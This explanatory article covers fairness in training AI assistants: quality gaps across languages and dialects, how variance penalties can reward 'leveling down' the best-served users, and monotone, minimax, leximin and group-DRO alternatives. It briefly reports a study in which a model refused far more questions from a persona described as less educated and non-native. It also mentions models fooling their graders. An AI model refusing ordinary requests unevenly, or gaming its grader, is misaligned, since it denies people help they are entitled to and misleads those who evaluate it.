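# When equalizing an AI assistant's quality across users or domains makes the best-served worse off

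## What does it mean to equalize an assistant's quality, and who can lose by it?

An AI assistant is a large language model that a company has trained to answer requests in conversation and, increasingly, to carry out tasks with software tools. One model usually serves all users, in dozens of languages and on many subjects, but it serves some users and handles some subjects better than others. Its *quality* for a group of users, or for a domain (a kind of task, such as mathematics or medical questions), is how well it performs for them on a stated measure, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. Equalizing quality means changing the model to narrow the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups or domains.

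Equalizing an assistant's quality may help the users it serves worst, but the gap can also narrow because quality falls for the users it serves best. Those users then lose something, and perhaps nobody gains. Which of these happens depends on the training method, so it helps to start with how developers train an assistant.

### What training maximizes

A developer first pretrains the model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue a sentence but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows into three methods: instruction fine-tuning, on examples of requests with good answers; preference training, on judgments of which of two answers is better; and reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics. The classic form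 of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, write out the standard formulas. People look at a prompt x with two answers to it and mark the one they prefer. From these marks the developer fits a reward model, a second network that gives each answer y a score r(x, y). The fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

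σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a larger difference means a surer choice. The developer then adjusts the assistant to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the assistant in training, represented as probabilities over possible answers, and π₀ is the same assistant before this stage began. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved from π₀, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that change. Lambert's reason for such restraints is that the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, and an assistant that maximizes the proxy too hard gets worse at giving them what they want. A popular algorithm for this stage, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. "Group" here means a batch of answers,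 not a group of people.

Groups of people enter both formulas only through the average. If group A supplies 90 percent of the prompts and group B the other 10, the average is 0.9 times A's reward plus 0.1 times B's, and a one-point loss for A cancels a nine-point gain for B. Real proportions can be far more lopsided. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that people used many languages, including Arabic, less than a hundredth as often as English. If training prompts followed those proportions, no improvement in Arabic on a 100-point scale could make up for the loss of a single point in English. Use was higher only in languages where models reached a score of about 65 on a multilingual exam benchmark, so a group may be small partly because the assistant serves it badly, though this correlation doesn't show which came first. A developer can also rebalance the data,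 and then the developer chooses the weights.

A group's size also affects the reward model. Suppose 80 percent of judges prefer a long answer to some prompt, 20 percent prefer a short one, and the reward model has no information about who is asking. It then fits the data best by scoring the long answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and β is 1, the optimal assistant gives the long answer four times as often as the short one, matching the split among judges. If β is 0.1, it gives the long answer about a million times as often, so the minority almost never gets the short answer it prefers. *PAFO* (2026) accordingly treats any reward model trained on mixed data as a model of the majority's preferences.

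That kind of suppression requires people to disagree about the same prompt. When groups send different prompts, say in Hindi and in English, the objective has a separate best solution for each prompt: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). This solution doesn't depend on how many people ask in each language, so with unlimited capacity and data, an assistant could serve both groups as well as the reward model allows. Actual assistants have one shared set of weights and a finite amount of training, and maximizing average reward directs that training to where each unit of it raises the average most. This favors large groups, because each improvement counts many times, and easy groups, because improvements take less training.

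*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) argues that a preference for concise answers is easier to satisfy than one for highly technical answers, so training toward a single objective drifts toward easy and common preferences. Its method scores each answer against the past rewards of users with the same preference. On a film-recommendation task, this raised accuracy from 63.79 to 65.77 percent. The gain is small, and because it is an average, it doesn't show which users benefited. The diagnosis is also open to some doubt, because GRPO as the paper presents it already compares answers for one user and one prompt, which should cancel much of the difference between easy and hard users.

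Differences in a reward model's average scores across fields do not show that an assistant trained on it will serve some fields worse. Song and colleagues had eight reward models score 2,000 research abstracts from each of eight academic fields, assuming that the abstracts were equally good. For every reward model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly in average score. But adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the optimal assistant, so a reward model could lower all its economics scores by the same amount without making the assistant worse for economists. Economists would be harmed if the reward model ranked the answers to their questions badly, which average scores don't measure.

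### Gaps in current assistants

A gap in quality is easier to measure than to explain. For two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six commercial chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on the same day's BBC reporting in six languages. Accuracy was between 88.9 and 91.3 percent in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, so the chatbots were not generally worse outside English. In Hindi it was 79.3 percent, and all six chatbots did worst there. They wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often turned up an English page on the same topic with different details, and they answered from that. Part of the gap also reflects subject matter, because the BBC's Hindi service carries more local stories, which chatbots handle poorly in every language.

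The penalty is larger on longer tasks. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a benchmark for AI agents into ten languages. The agents work in a simulated phone environment with email, a calendar and other apps, and a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. All seven agents scored higher in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7 percent of tasks in English and 73.6 percent on average in the other languages. Some of that gap is an artifact of the test, since the researchers attributed 55 percent of it to the agent, 35 percent to faulty translation and 10 percent to the automatic grader. The gap also depends on how success is measured. Claude's grows from 9.1 points to 14.0 if only one attempt counts, and to 17.5 if all three must succeed.

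Neither of these comparisons involved ordinary users. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people to complete retail tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with a customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent. The rates for young participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from those for young Americans. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may do better. It is also unclear how much of the difference the agent caused, because the researchers attributed 62 percent of a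 sample of 45 failed conversations to the user.

The evidence on education is thinner. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT placed short invented biographies before test questions. According to MIT News, in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (2026), Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11 percent of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. The models tested date from 2024, and the paper, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), does not cover effects on actual users. A more recent test with invented personas, *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), found that the accuracy of frontier models varied by at most 0.8 points across personas, but it covered only questions about Igbo culture.

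The quality of an assistant's answers may depend more on how people write than on who they say they are. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models the same requests in more and less fluent English. One extra point on a four-point scale for a single aspect of fluency, such as organization or spelling, was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with answers that scored 0.21 points higher. A machine wrote the variants, so the results could differ for real non-native writing.

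The strongest recent models have narrowed some of these gaps but not closed them. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in low-resource languages on one task, but only from 37.4 to 36.2 on summarization. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested six frontier models on Nigerian statistics and found that accuracy was highest in English, followed by Nigerian Pidgin, then Hausa and Igbo, then Yorùbá. This order matches how much of the web is in each language.

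### Four models with a smaller gap

Suppose a developer wants to address such a gap in an assistant that serves two groups, A and B. The assistant's quality for each group is a number between 0 and 1. M0 is the current assistant, and M1 to M4 are retrained versions.

| Model | Quality for A | Quality for B | Gap | Change from M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | starting point |
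| M1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | leveling down |
| M2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | trade-off |
| M3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 | leveling up |
| M4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | steep trade-off |

*Leveling down* narrows a gap by making the better-served worse off while nobody gains. In M1, A loses 0.20 and B gains nothing. *Leveling up* makes the worse-served better off while nobody loses, as in M3. In a *trade-off*, one group gains and another loses. In M2, A loses 0.10 and B gains 0.15, whereas in M4, A loses 0.30 and B gains only 0.05. Economists would also call M3 a *Pareto improvement* on M0 because it makes at least one group better off and none worse off. A model is *Pareto efficient* when no such improvement is available.

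All four versions have a smaller gap than M0, so a developer who announces only that the gap has shrunk could have built any of them. Ranking the versions by gap is worse, because it puts M4 first and M3 last, although M3 is better than M4 for both groups.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, make this complaint about much research on fair classifiers. They say its measures capture disparity between groups but ignore how a system reached parity. They use "levelling down" somewhat more broadly, to include methods that raise the weak but needlessly lower the strong. M2 shows why. If the developer could have built M3, then moving from M0 to M3 would have raised B to 0.55, and choosing M2 over M3 lowers A by 0.10 without benefiting anyone. If M3 was out of reach, A's loss may have been necessary for B's gain. The quality scores of M0 and M2 don't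 differ between the two cases, so telling the cases apart takes some knowledge of which other models the developer could have built.

A growing gap can also be misleading, because both sides may be improving. Caciolai and colleagues ran four sizes of one model family, Qwen 3.5, on their agent tasks. From the smallest model to the largest, success in English rose from about 18 to 32 percent, and average success in the other ten languages rose from about 10 to 19 percent. The gap grew from 8.1 to 12.7 points, so a developer with a strict target for the gap would have had to reject the larger model.

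Average quality is also not enough on its own. It always ranks M1 below M0, correctly, but it ranks M2 above M0 only if A makes up less than 60 percent of users, and M4 above M0 only if A makes up less than a seventh. Its ranking of a trade-off therefore depends on the relative sizes of the groups, whatever one thinks B is owed. Reporting each group's quality before and after the change is more informative.

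If A and B are domains instead of groups, the arithmetic stays the same, but it is harder to identify who loses because a domain is not a set of people. When a developer lowers an assistant's quality in mathematics to match its quality in law, the users who ask it mathematical questions lose, and some of them may belong to groups that it already serves badly.

Experiments can show which way a particular method, such as a penalty on the variance of quality across groups, moves the model (toward M1, M2, M3 or M4), provided the experimenters publish each group's quality. Which of these moves is justified is a moral question. M3 needs little defense. M1 is harder to defend because it is unclear what anyone gains from it, and philosophers have turned this into an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Whether M2 or M4 is justified depends on how much A may lose for B's benefit, and two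 people who accept every measurement can still disagree about whether a 0.30 loss for A is too much for a 0.05 gain for B.

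## Which training objectives reward making the best-served group worse?

A training objective scores each candidate model, and training searches for a model with a better score. An objective rewards leveling down if the score improves when a model gets worse for the better-served group A and stays the same for group B. An objective is *monotone* if its score never improves when one group gets worse and no group gets better. Average quality is monotone. Adding a penalty on the variance of quality across groups is a natural way to ask for smaller gaps, but the resulting objective is not monotone, because it rewards leveling down whenever the gap is large enough.

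Researchers usually write objectives in terms of loss, where lower is better. Here a group's loss is 1 minus the quality it gets, so M0, the current assistant in the earlier example, has a loss of 0.20 for A and 0.60 for B.

### The variance penalty

Let a be the loss for A and b the larger loss for B, and let the two groups count equally. Each loss lies (b − a)/2 away from the average, so the variance is (b − a)²/4. A developer who adds this variance to the average loss, with a strength λ, minimizes

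L = (a + b)/2 + (λ/4)(b − a)².

Raising a makes the average worse, but it also narrows the gap and so reduces the penalty. The derivative shows which effect is larger:

∂L/∂a = ½ [1 − λ(b − a)].

The derivative in a is negative once the gap b − a exceeds 1/λ, so making the assistant worse for A then lowers L even if B gains nothing. The derivative in b is ½ [1 + λ(b − a)], which is always positive, so the objective also rewards making the assistant better for B.

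With λ = 5, the threshold is a gap of 0.20, and M0 has a gap of 0.40. M0 scores 0.40 + 1.25 × 0.16 = 0.60, and M1, the leveled-down version, scores 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.04 = 0.55. Lower scores are better, so the objective ranks M1 above M0.

L also gives M2 and M3 the same score, 0.403, although M3 is better for A by 0.10 and equal for B. With b fixed at 0.45, L is a parabola in a with its minimum at a = 0.25, and the two models' losses for A, 0.30 and 0.20, are equally far from that minimum. A developer with M3 could improve its score to 0.40 by lowering A's quality from 0.80 to 0.75, again without helping B.

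A weaker penalty avoids this. With λ = 2, the threshold rises to 0.50, M0 scores 0.48, which is better than M1's 0.52, and M3 has the best score of all. At intermediate values of λ, the penalty can reward a little leveling down without rewarding a lot. Narrowing the gap from g to h only by lowering A's quality improves the score if the average of g and h exceeds 1/λ. For the step from M0 to M1, that average is 0.30, so M1 scores better than M0 only when λ exceeds 3.33. With λ = 3, M1 scores slightly worse than M0, but lowering A's quality from 0.80 to about 0.73 would still improve the score.

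The safe values of λ depend on the scale used to measure quality. If quality runs from 0 to 1, no gap can exceed 1, so a λ of 1 or less never rewards leveling down. If the developer switches to percentage points and keeps λ = 5, the objective rewards leveling down whenever the gap exceeds a fifth of a point. The developer would have to reduce λ to 0.05 to restore the original objective. Some losses and rewards used in training have no upper limit, so no λ can be guaranteed safe for them in advance.

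Group sizes also matter if the developer weights the groups by their share of users. For any number of groups, the penalty rewards harming a group once its loss is more than 1/(2λ) below the weighted average. If A makes up 90 percent of users, the average stays close to A's own loss, and with λ = 5 the gap would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If A makes up 10 percent, a gap of just over 0.11 is enough. The users most at risk of leveling down are therefore those in a small, well-served group.

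The best-known variance penalty, V-REx, counts every domain equally. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, designed it for models that must work in domains absent from their training data. It adds β times the variance to the sum of the losses, not their average, so for two domains the threshold is 2/β. They acknowledge that the method may increase the loss on the best domains. They accept this because a model may do well in a domain by relying on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere, such as recognizing cows by the grass behind them. This reasoning applies to an assistant only if its high quality for A rests on such a shortcut. If the assistant is simply better at English than Hindi, making its English worse does not prepare it for new domains.

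Krueger and colleagues also concede that the penalty can't distinguish a domain the model has learned badly from one whose data are inherently noisy. If the data are noisy, training can't reduce that domain's loss, b, and the penalty may make the model's predictions equally bad in every domain.

### The same flaw in portfolio theory

Investors have used a version of this formula for decades. In classical portfolio theory, an investor values a risky payoff at its average minus some multiple of its variance. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, repeat an example of what can go wrong. One asset pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely states, and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. The second pays more in one state and the same in the others. But average minus variance is 1.25 for the first and 0.56 for the second,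 so an investor who follows the formula buys the first.

This becomes the problem of leveling down when groups of users replace the states of the world. Williamson and Menon (2019) make this connection in *Fairness risk measures*, where they define fairness as a low deviation among the groups' average losses and measure it with tools from mathematical finance.

*Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) offers a fix from finance. It describes an investor who can improve the ratio of average to standard deviation by giving away 0.9 in the most profitable state. The paper's monotone version of the formula lets the investor set money aside in this way before computing the value, so there is no longer a reason to prefer the poorer asset. This version is the smallest change that makes the formula monotone.

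The same repair works for an assistant. Before computing L, the developer can raise the value used for A's loss to whatever level makes L lowest, without changing A's actual quality. With λ = 5, M0 then scores 0.55, as it would if a were 0.40. M3 scores 0.40 and now beats M2, which scores 0.403.

However, M0 now ties with M1, so the repaired objective no longer rewards A's loss but doesn't penalize it either. Wang, Chen and colleagues object to the investor's version for this reason. They propose a stricter formula in which an extra unit of payoff adds at least some minimum value in every state. With such a minimum for every group, M0 would beat M1.

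### From a threshold to a training step

The derivative assumes that training can change A's loss without changing B's. In an actual model, both losses depend on the same weights, so a change that hurts A might hurt B too. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao et al., 2026) proves that the problem persists even when the groups share weights.

They train a language model on requests that come in two forms. In the "anchor" form, such as a multiple-choice question, a program can check the answer. In the open-ended form, another model grades it, less reliably. These are domains and not groups of people, but the objective is the same L, with a as the anchor's loss and b as the open-ended one. Their Theorem A.3 sets three conditions on the model at its current weights:

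- The open-ended loss is higher than the anchor's.
- The gradient of the anchor's loss, meaning the direction in which a change of weights raises it fastest, is not zero.
- The gradient of the open-ended loss is either zero or not parallel to the anchor's.

If these conditions hold and λ exceeds 1/(b − a), some small change to the weights lowers L while raising the anchor's loss.

The proof constructs the direction by subtracting from the gradient of a the part that lies along the gradient of b. The third condition guarantees that the remainder is not zero. Moving along it raises a and, to a first approximation, leaves b unchanged. L therefore changes in proportion to ½ [1 − λ(b − a)], the same expression as before, which is negative above the threshold. Exactly parallel gradients would be very unlikely in a network with billions of weights, so the conditions are easy to meet.

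The theorem proves that a harmful direction exists, but not that training will follow it. Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers L fastest, and at M0 with λ = 5, a small improvement in B lowers L three times as much as an equal deterioration in A. If the gradients for A and B are equally long, a step makes A worse only if the cosine of the angle between them is below one third. If most of what helps B also helps A, the cosine is higher and A keeps improving, even though the gap is twice the threshold.

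When the gradients for A and B are equally long, such a step also improves B, so any loss to A is part of a trade-off. Pure leveling down becomes likely when B's gradient is close to zero, either because training has run out of ways to improve B or because B's data are too noisy to learn from. Making A worse is then the only way left to shrink the penalty. In the experiments of Wang, Yao and colleagues, adding V-REx usually lowered accuracy, but an average can't show whether that was a trade-off or pure leveling down.

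Their remedy is to treat the anchor's loss as a fixed number when computing the gradient of the penalty. The penalty then pulls the open-ended loss toward the anchor's without pulling the anchor's loss in return. They acknowledge that the anchor can still get worse, since the rest of the objective acts on the same weights.

The remedy has two further limits if A and B are groups of people. First, if B came to be served much better than A, the penalty would push B back down. That makes sense when a high open-ended score probably means the model has fooled its grader, but not when B's users are getting better answers. Second, the remedy changes only the gradient. The value of the penalty still falls when A gets worse, so a developer who used that value to choose among finished models could still pick a leveled-down one.

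### Other ways to ask for smaller gaps

The variance penalty has many alternatives, and they treat the five models differently. In this table a lower score is better.

| Objective | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Can it reward leveling down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.525 | No |
| Variance penalty, λ = 2 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.386 | 0.356 | 0.526 | Yes, at gaps above 0.5 |
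| Variance penalty, λ = 5 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.528 | Yes, at gaps above 0.2 |
| Standard-deviation penalty, c = 2 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.575 | Yes, at any gap |
| Worst-group loss | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.550 | No |
| Soft minimum, k = 10 | 0.533 | 0.543 | 0.401 | 0.389 | 0.528 | No |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 0.447 | 0.510 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.526 | No |

A *parity constraint* isn't in the table because it doesn't score models. It excludes every model whose losses aren't equal across groups, perhaps within some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, it excludes all of these models except M4. It would also admit a model with a quality of 0.40 for everyone, which a developer could produce from M0 just by making A worse. Similarly, the spread measures in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) are zero whenever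 groups are perfectly equal, whatever their shared level. A variance penalty approaches a parity constraint as the developer strengthens it. Krueger and colleagues prove that V-REx allows no difference at all as β grows without limit, and the threshold 1/λ likewise shrinks to zero as λ grows.

A penalty on the *standard deviation* looks like a milder choice, since it grows in proportion to the gap and not to its square. For two equal groups the standard deviation is half the gap, so adding c times the standard deviation to the average loss gives

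½ [(1 − c)a + (1 + c)b].

The weight on A's loss is positive if c is below 1 and negative if c is above 1, regardless of the size of the gap. Leveling down therefore always improves the score when c = 2. M2 then has the best score in the table, and M3 ties with M4 even though M3 is better for both groups.

The limit on c falls as the number of groups grows. With n equally weighted groups, the objective is monotone only if c is at most 1/√(n − 1), which is one third for ten groups. If an assistant serves English speakers well and the speakers of nine other languages equally badly, an objective with c = 0.5 would reward making its English worse, even though that value is harmless with two groups.

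One way to avoid rewarding harm to the best-served group is to penalize only the losses above the average. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) uses such a penalty, the *upper semideviation*, to keep risk similar across a system's units, and *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) applies measures from the same family to classifiers that serve several groups. Making the best-served group worse still shrinks the penalty a little, because it raises the average with which the weaker groups are compared. But the penalty can't shrink by more than the average loss rises, so as long as the penalty's coefficient is at most 1, the sum of the average loss and the weighted penalty never improves, for any number of groups.

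The *worst-group loss* is the larger of a and b. It is monotone, since making A worse can never reduce it. But it does not depend on a while A is ahead, so it ties M0 with M1 and M2 with M3. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) handles such ties by considering only Pareto efficient models. For two equal groups, the standard-deviation penalty equals the worst-group loss at c = 1, where the weight on A reaches zero. Krueger and colleagues describe an objective, MM-REx, that goes further and puts negative weights on all domains except the worst, so it also rewards leveling down.

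### The soft minimum and the power mean

A developer may want to favor the worst-served group without ignoring everyone else. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, a paper from Apple, use a *soft minimum* for a related problem. Their model gets several rewards for each answer, for example one for correctness and one for format, and they don't want a high reward on one to hide a failure on another. Applied to the quality of two groups, q₁ and q₂, their formula is

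S = −(1/k) · ln[(e^(−k·q₁) + e^(−k·q₂))/2].

S is the average quality when k is close to zero and approaches the lower of the two as k grows. The table shows 1 − S, so lower is better there too.

Montero and colleagues present their method as a way of regularizing variance, and for small gaps that is accurate. If k times each group's distance from the average is small, then

S ≈ average quality − (k/2) · variance.

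Setting k = 2λ therefore gives the soft minimum nearly the same effect as the variance penalty when the groups are close together. The table uses k = 10 and λ = 5. For M4, which has a gap of 0.05, the two objectives give the same value to three decimal places. For M0, which has a gap of 0.40, they give 0.533 and 0.600, and M1 is an improvement under only one of them.

The weights explain the disagreement. A small change in A's quality changes S by that amount times

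e^(−k·q₁) / (e^(−k·q₁) + e^(−k·q₂)),

with q₁ as A's quality. Exponentials are never negative, so this weight is positive at every gap. At a gap of 0.10 it is 0.27, and the corresponding weight under the variance penalty is 0.25. At 0.20 the weights are 0.12 and zero. At 0.40, the soft minimum still gives A a weight of 0.018, while under the variance penalty the weight has fallen to −0.5. The soft minimum is therefore monotone everywhere, and strictly so: making A worse always costs something, if sometimes very little. The variance formula is only an approximation to it, and a developer who replaces the soft minimum with that approximation brings leveling down back in. Montero and colleagues also tested such an explicit variance penalty alongside the soft minimum.

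The *power mean* favors the worse-served in another way. It raises each loss to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

((a^p + b^p)/2)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the power mean of the losses is the average loss, and as p grows it approaches the worst-group loss. For positive losses and any p of at least 1, it increases when either loss increases, so it is strictly monotone. At p = 2 its square equals the square of the average loss plus the variance. An objective can therefore contain a variance term and still be monotone, if the rest of the formula rises enough when a group gets worse to outweigh any fall in the variance. If we take the exponential of each quality, the logarithm of the power mean of order −k of those exponentials is exactly the soft minimum S.

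### What monotone objectives still permit

A monotonic objective never rewards making A worse when B gains nothing, but it can reward doing so when B gains even a little. Both the worst-group loss and the soft minimum with k = 10 rank M4 above M0, although A loses 0.30 under M4 and B gains only 0.05. The power mean with p = 2 ranks M0 first, but with p = 6 it would also choose M4.

These objectives differ in how much A may lose for B's benefit. Starting from M0, a small gain for B offsets a loss to A of the same size under the average, three times the size under the power mean with p = 2, and about 55 times the size under the soft minimum with k = 10. Under the worst-group loss, there is no limit while A stays ahead. The soft minimum's multiple falls as the groups converge, reaching about 1.6 at a gap of 0.05.

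Strict monotonicity does guarantee that the best-scoring model a developer could build is Pareto efficient, because any model that was better for A and no worse for B would score better still. At that optimum, A can't be served better without serving B worse. The worst-group loss lacks this guarantee, since a model that makes A worse off without helping B can tie for the best score, as M2 does with M3.

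Real training stops short of the optimum, so even under a strictly monotone objective, A may lose quality when B's improvement doesn't require it. The objective penalizes that loss, but with k = 10 and a gap of 0.40, A's quality has less than 2 percent of the weight, so recovering it would improve the objective very little.

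## What does minimizing the worst group's loss guarantee?

A model that minimizes the worst group's loss serves every group at least as well as any equal-loss model the developer could have trained. This is the main reason to prefer a worst-group objective to a parity constraint. But the guarantee doesn't cover comparisons with the current assistant, so the best-served group may still lose much of the quality it has now.

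*Minimax Pareto Fairness* applied the idea to classifiers in 2020, and *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gave algorithms that provably find such a model under certain conditions. ("Minimax" is short for minimizing the maximum.) Both papers start from the observation that some groups are harder to predict than others. If no model can make the harder group's error as low as the easier group's, the only way to equalize is to make more mistakes about the easier group. Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families concerned may be disadvantaged, so raising one group's error rate can't be justified as redistribution from rich to poor.

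### Why a minimax model is no worse than an equal one

Let E be a model with the same loss, c, for every group. Let M be a minimax model from the same class, which is the set of models the developer could train.

1. E's largest group loss is c, because all its group losses are c.
2. M has the smallest largest group loss of any model in the class, and E is in the class. M's largest group loss is therefore at most c.
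3. No group's loss under M exceeds M's largest group loss. Every group's loss under M is therefore at most c, which is its loss under E.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of groups, their sizes or the shape of the loss function. But E and M must come from the same class of models. If E can look up each user's group and M can't, E may be better. M must also have the lowest worst-group loss in that class, not just the lowest that one training run found. Both models must use the same loss, so the proof doesn't apply if E equalizes false positive rates while M minimizes the worst overall error. An approximate version still holds if E's losses differ by up to t and M's worst loss is within ε of the minimum. In that case, M's loss for any group is at most t + ε higher than E's.

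Diana and colleagues compared minimax models with equal-error models on several datasets. When they forecast bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups, the only difference was that the equal-error model had larger errors for winter and autumn. On arrest records from a Florida county, the minimax model's error rates ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325, while the equal-error model's were all between 0.38 and 0.39. Equalizing the errors there made predictions worse for every group, including the one with the highest error under the minimax model.

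The guarantee is much weaker when the comparison is with M0, the current assistant in the running example. M0's worst-group loss is 0.60, so a minimax model's is at most 0.60. B therefore can't end up worse off than it is now, but the guarantee allows A's quality to fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

### Ties and the Pareto condition

If no available model can raise B's quality above 0.40, then M0, M1 and a model with a quality of 0.40 for everyone all minimize the worst group's loss. The minimax criterion therefore permits leveling every other group down to 0.40.

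The Pareto condition in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* rules out M1 and the equal model. Diana and colleagues break ties by choosing the model with the lowest average error among those that keep every group's error below a chosen limit. This also rules out M1. A developer can sometimes lower the average error considerably by setting the limit slightly above the minimax value.

Ties of this kind are impossible if the loss is strictly convex, which means that a blend of two different models always has a lower loss than the average of their losses. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) proves that every minimax model is Pareto efficient under this condition. If M0 and M1 were both available, an equal blend would have a loss below 0.60 for B and below 0.30 for A. Its worst-group loss would be smaller than that of either model, so neither M0 nor M1 could be minimax.

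Ordinary convexity doesn't guarantee that every minimax model is Pareto efficient, because it allows the blend to be exactly as good as the average. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) state otherwise in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*. Consider a model with one adjustable number v, where A's loss is 0.20 + v² and B's loss is 0.60 for every v. Both losses are convex. Every v with v² ≤ 0.40 gives a minimax model, including M1 at v² = 0.20, but only v = 0 is Pareto efficient.

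The loss of a large neural network isn't even convex in its weights, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their results weaken for models with very many parameters. So a developer training an assistant should not assume that minimizing the worst group's loss will exclude M1, and should add a tie-breaking rule.

### Leximin

With three or more groups, several Pareto efficient models can have the same worst-group loss. Suppose one model has losses of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.50 for groups A, B and C, and another has losses of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.30. The first is better for A and the second for C. Choosing the model with the lower average loss would select the first, at 0.40 against about 0.42.

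*Leximin*, a rule that the economist Amartya Sen introduced to social choice theory in 1970, compares the worst-off groups first, then the next-worst if those are tied, and so on. Here the next-worst losses are 0.50 and 0.35, so leximin chooses the second model. It needs no separate Pareto condition, because it always chooses a model that is better for one group and no worse for any other. However, it gives the next-worst group the same absolute priority that the worst-group loss gives the worst. In this example, A's loss rises by 0.25 so that C's can fall by 0.20, and leximin would still choose the second model if A's loss rose to 0.49.

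Leximin is also very sensitive to measurement error, as Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) show in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*. In a version of their example, one model has error rates of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 for three groups, and another has 0.502, 0 and 0.50. The developer can also pick one of the two at random for each request. Exact leximin always uses the first model, because any use of the second raises the worst group's error. But if the developer overestimates the lowest achievable worst-group error by 0.001, an even mixture of the two models, with error rates of 0.501, 0.25 and 0.25, seems acceptable. Leximin then prefers the mixture because it halves the second-highest error, even though it raises the third group's error from 0 to 0.25. The paper proposes a more tolerant definition of leximin to address this instability.

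### How group distributionally robust optimization works

One way to minimize the worst group's loss is to find the worst-served group at every step and train only on that group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Their own method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), shifts attention between groups gradually. Each group g has a weight q_g. The weights add up to 1, and training repeats three steps:

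1. Draw a group g at random, draw an example from it, and compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and then divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Change the model in the direction that reduces ℓ, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight in the second step, so they have more influence on the model in the third. This leads toward minimizing the worst group's loss because that loss equals the largest possible weighted average of the group losses, reached by putting all the weight on the worst group. The second step changes the weights to increase the weighted average, and the third changes the model to reduce it.

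Diana and colleagues use a similar weight update in *Minimax Group Fairness*, but they fully retrain the model after each update. With K groups, they prove that ln K/(2ε²) retrainings are enough to come within ε of the minimax loss, if each one finds the best model for the current weights. For ten groups and an ε of 0.01, that is about 11,500 retrainings, which is feasible for a linear regression but not for a language model. Group DRO takes only one gradient step per update, so it needs about as much compute as ordinary training. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapt it to language models in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, where each group consists of prompts of similar difficulty.

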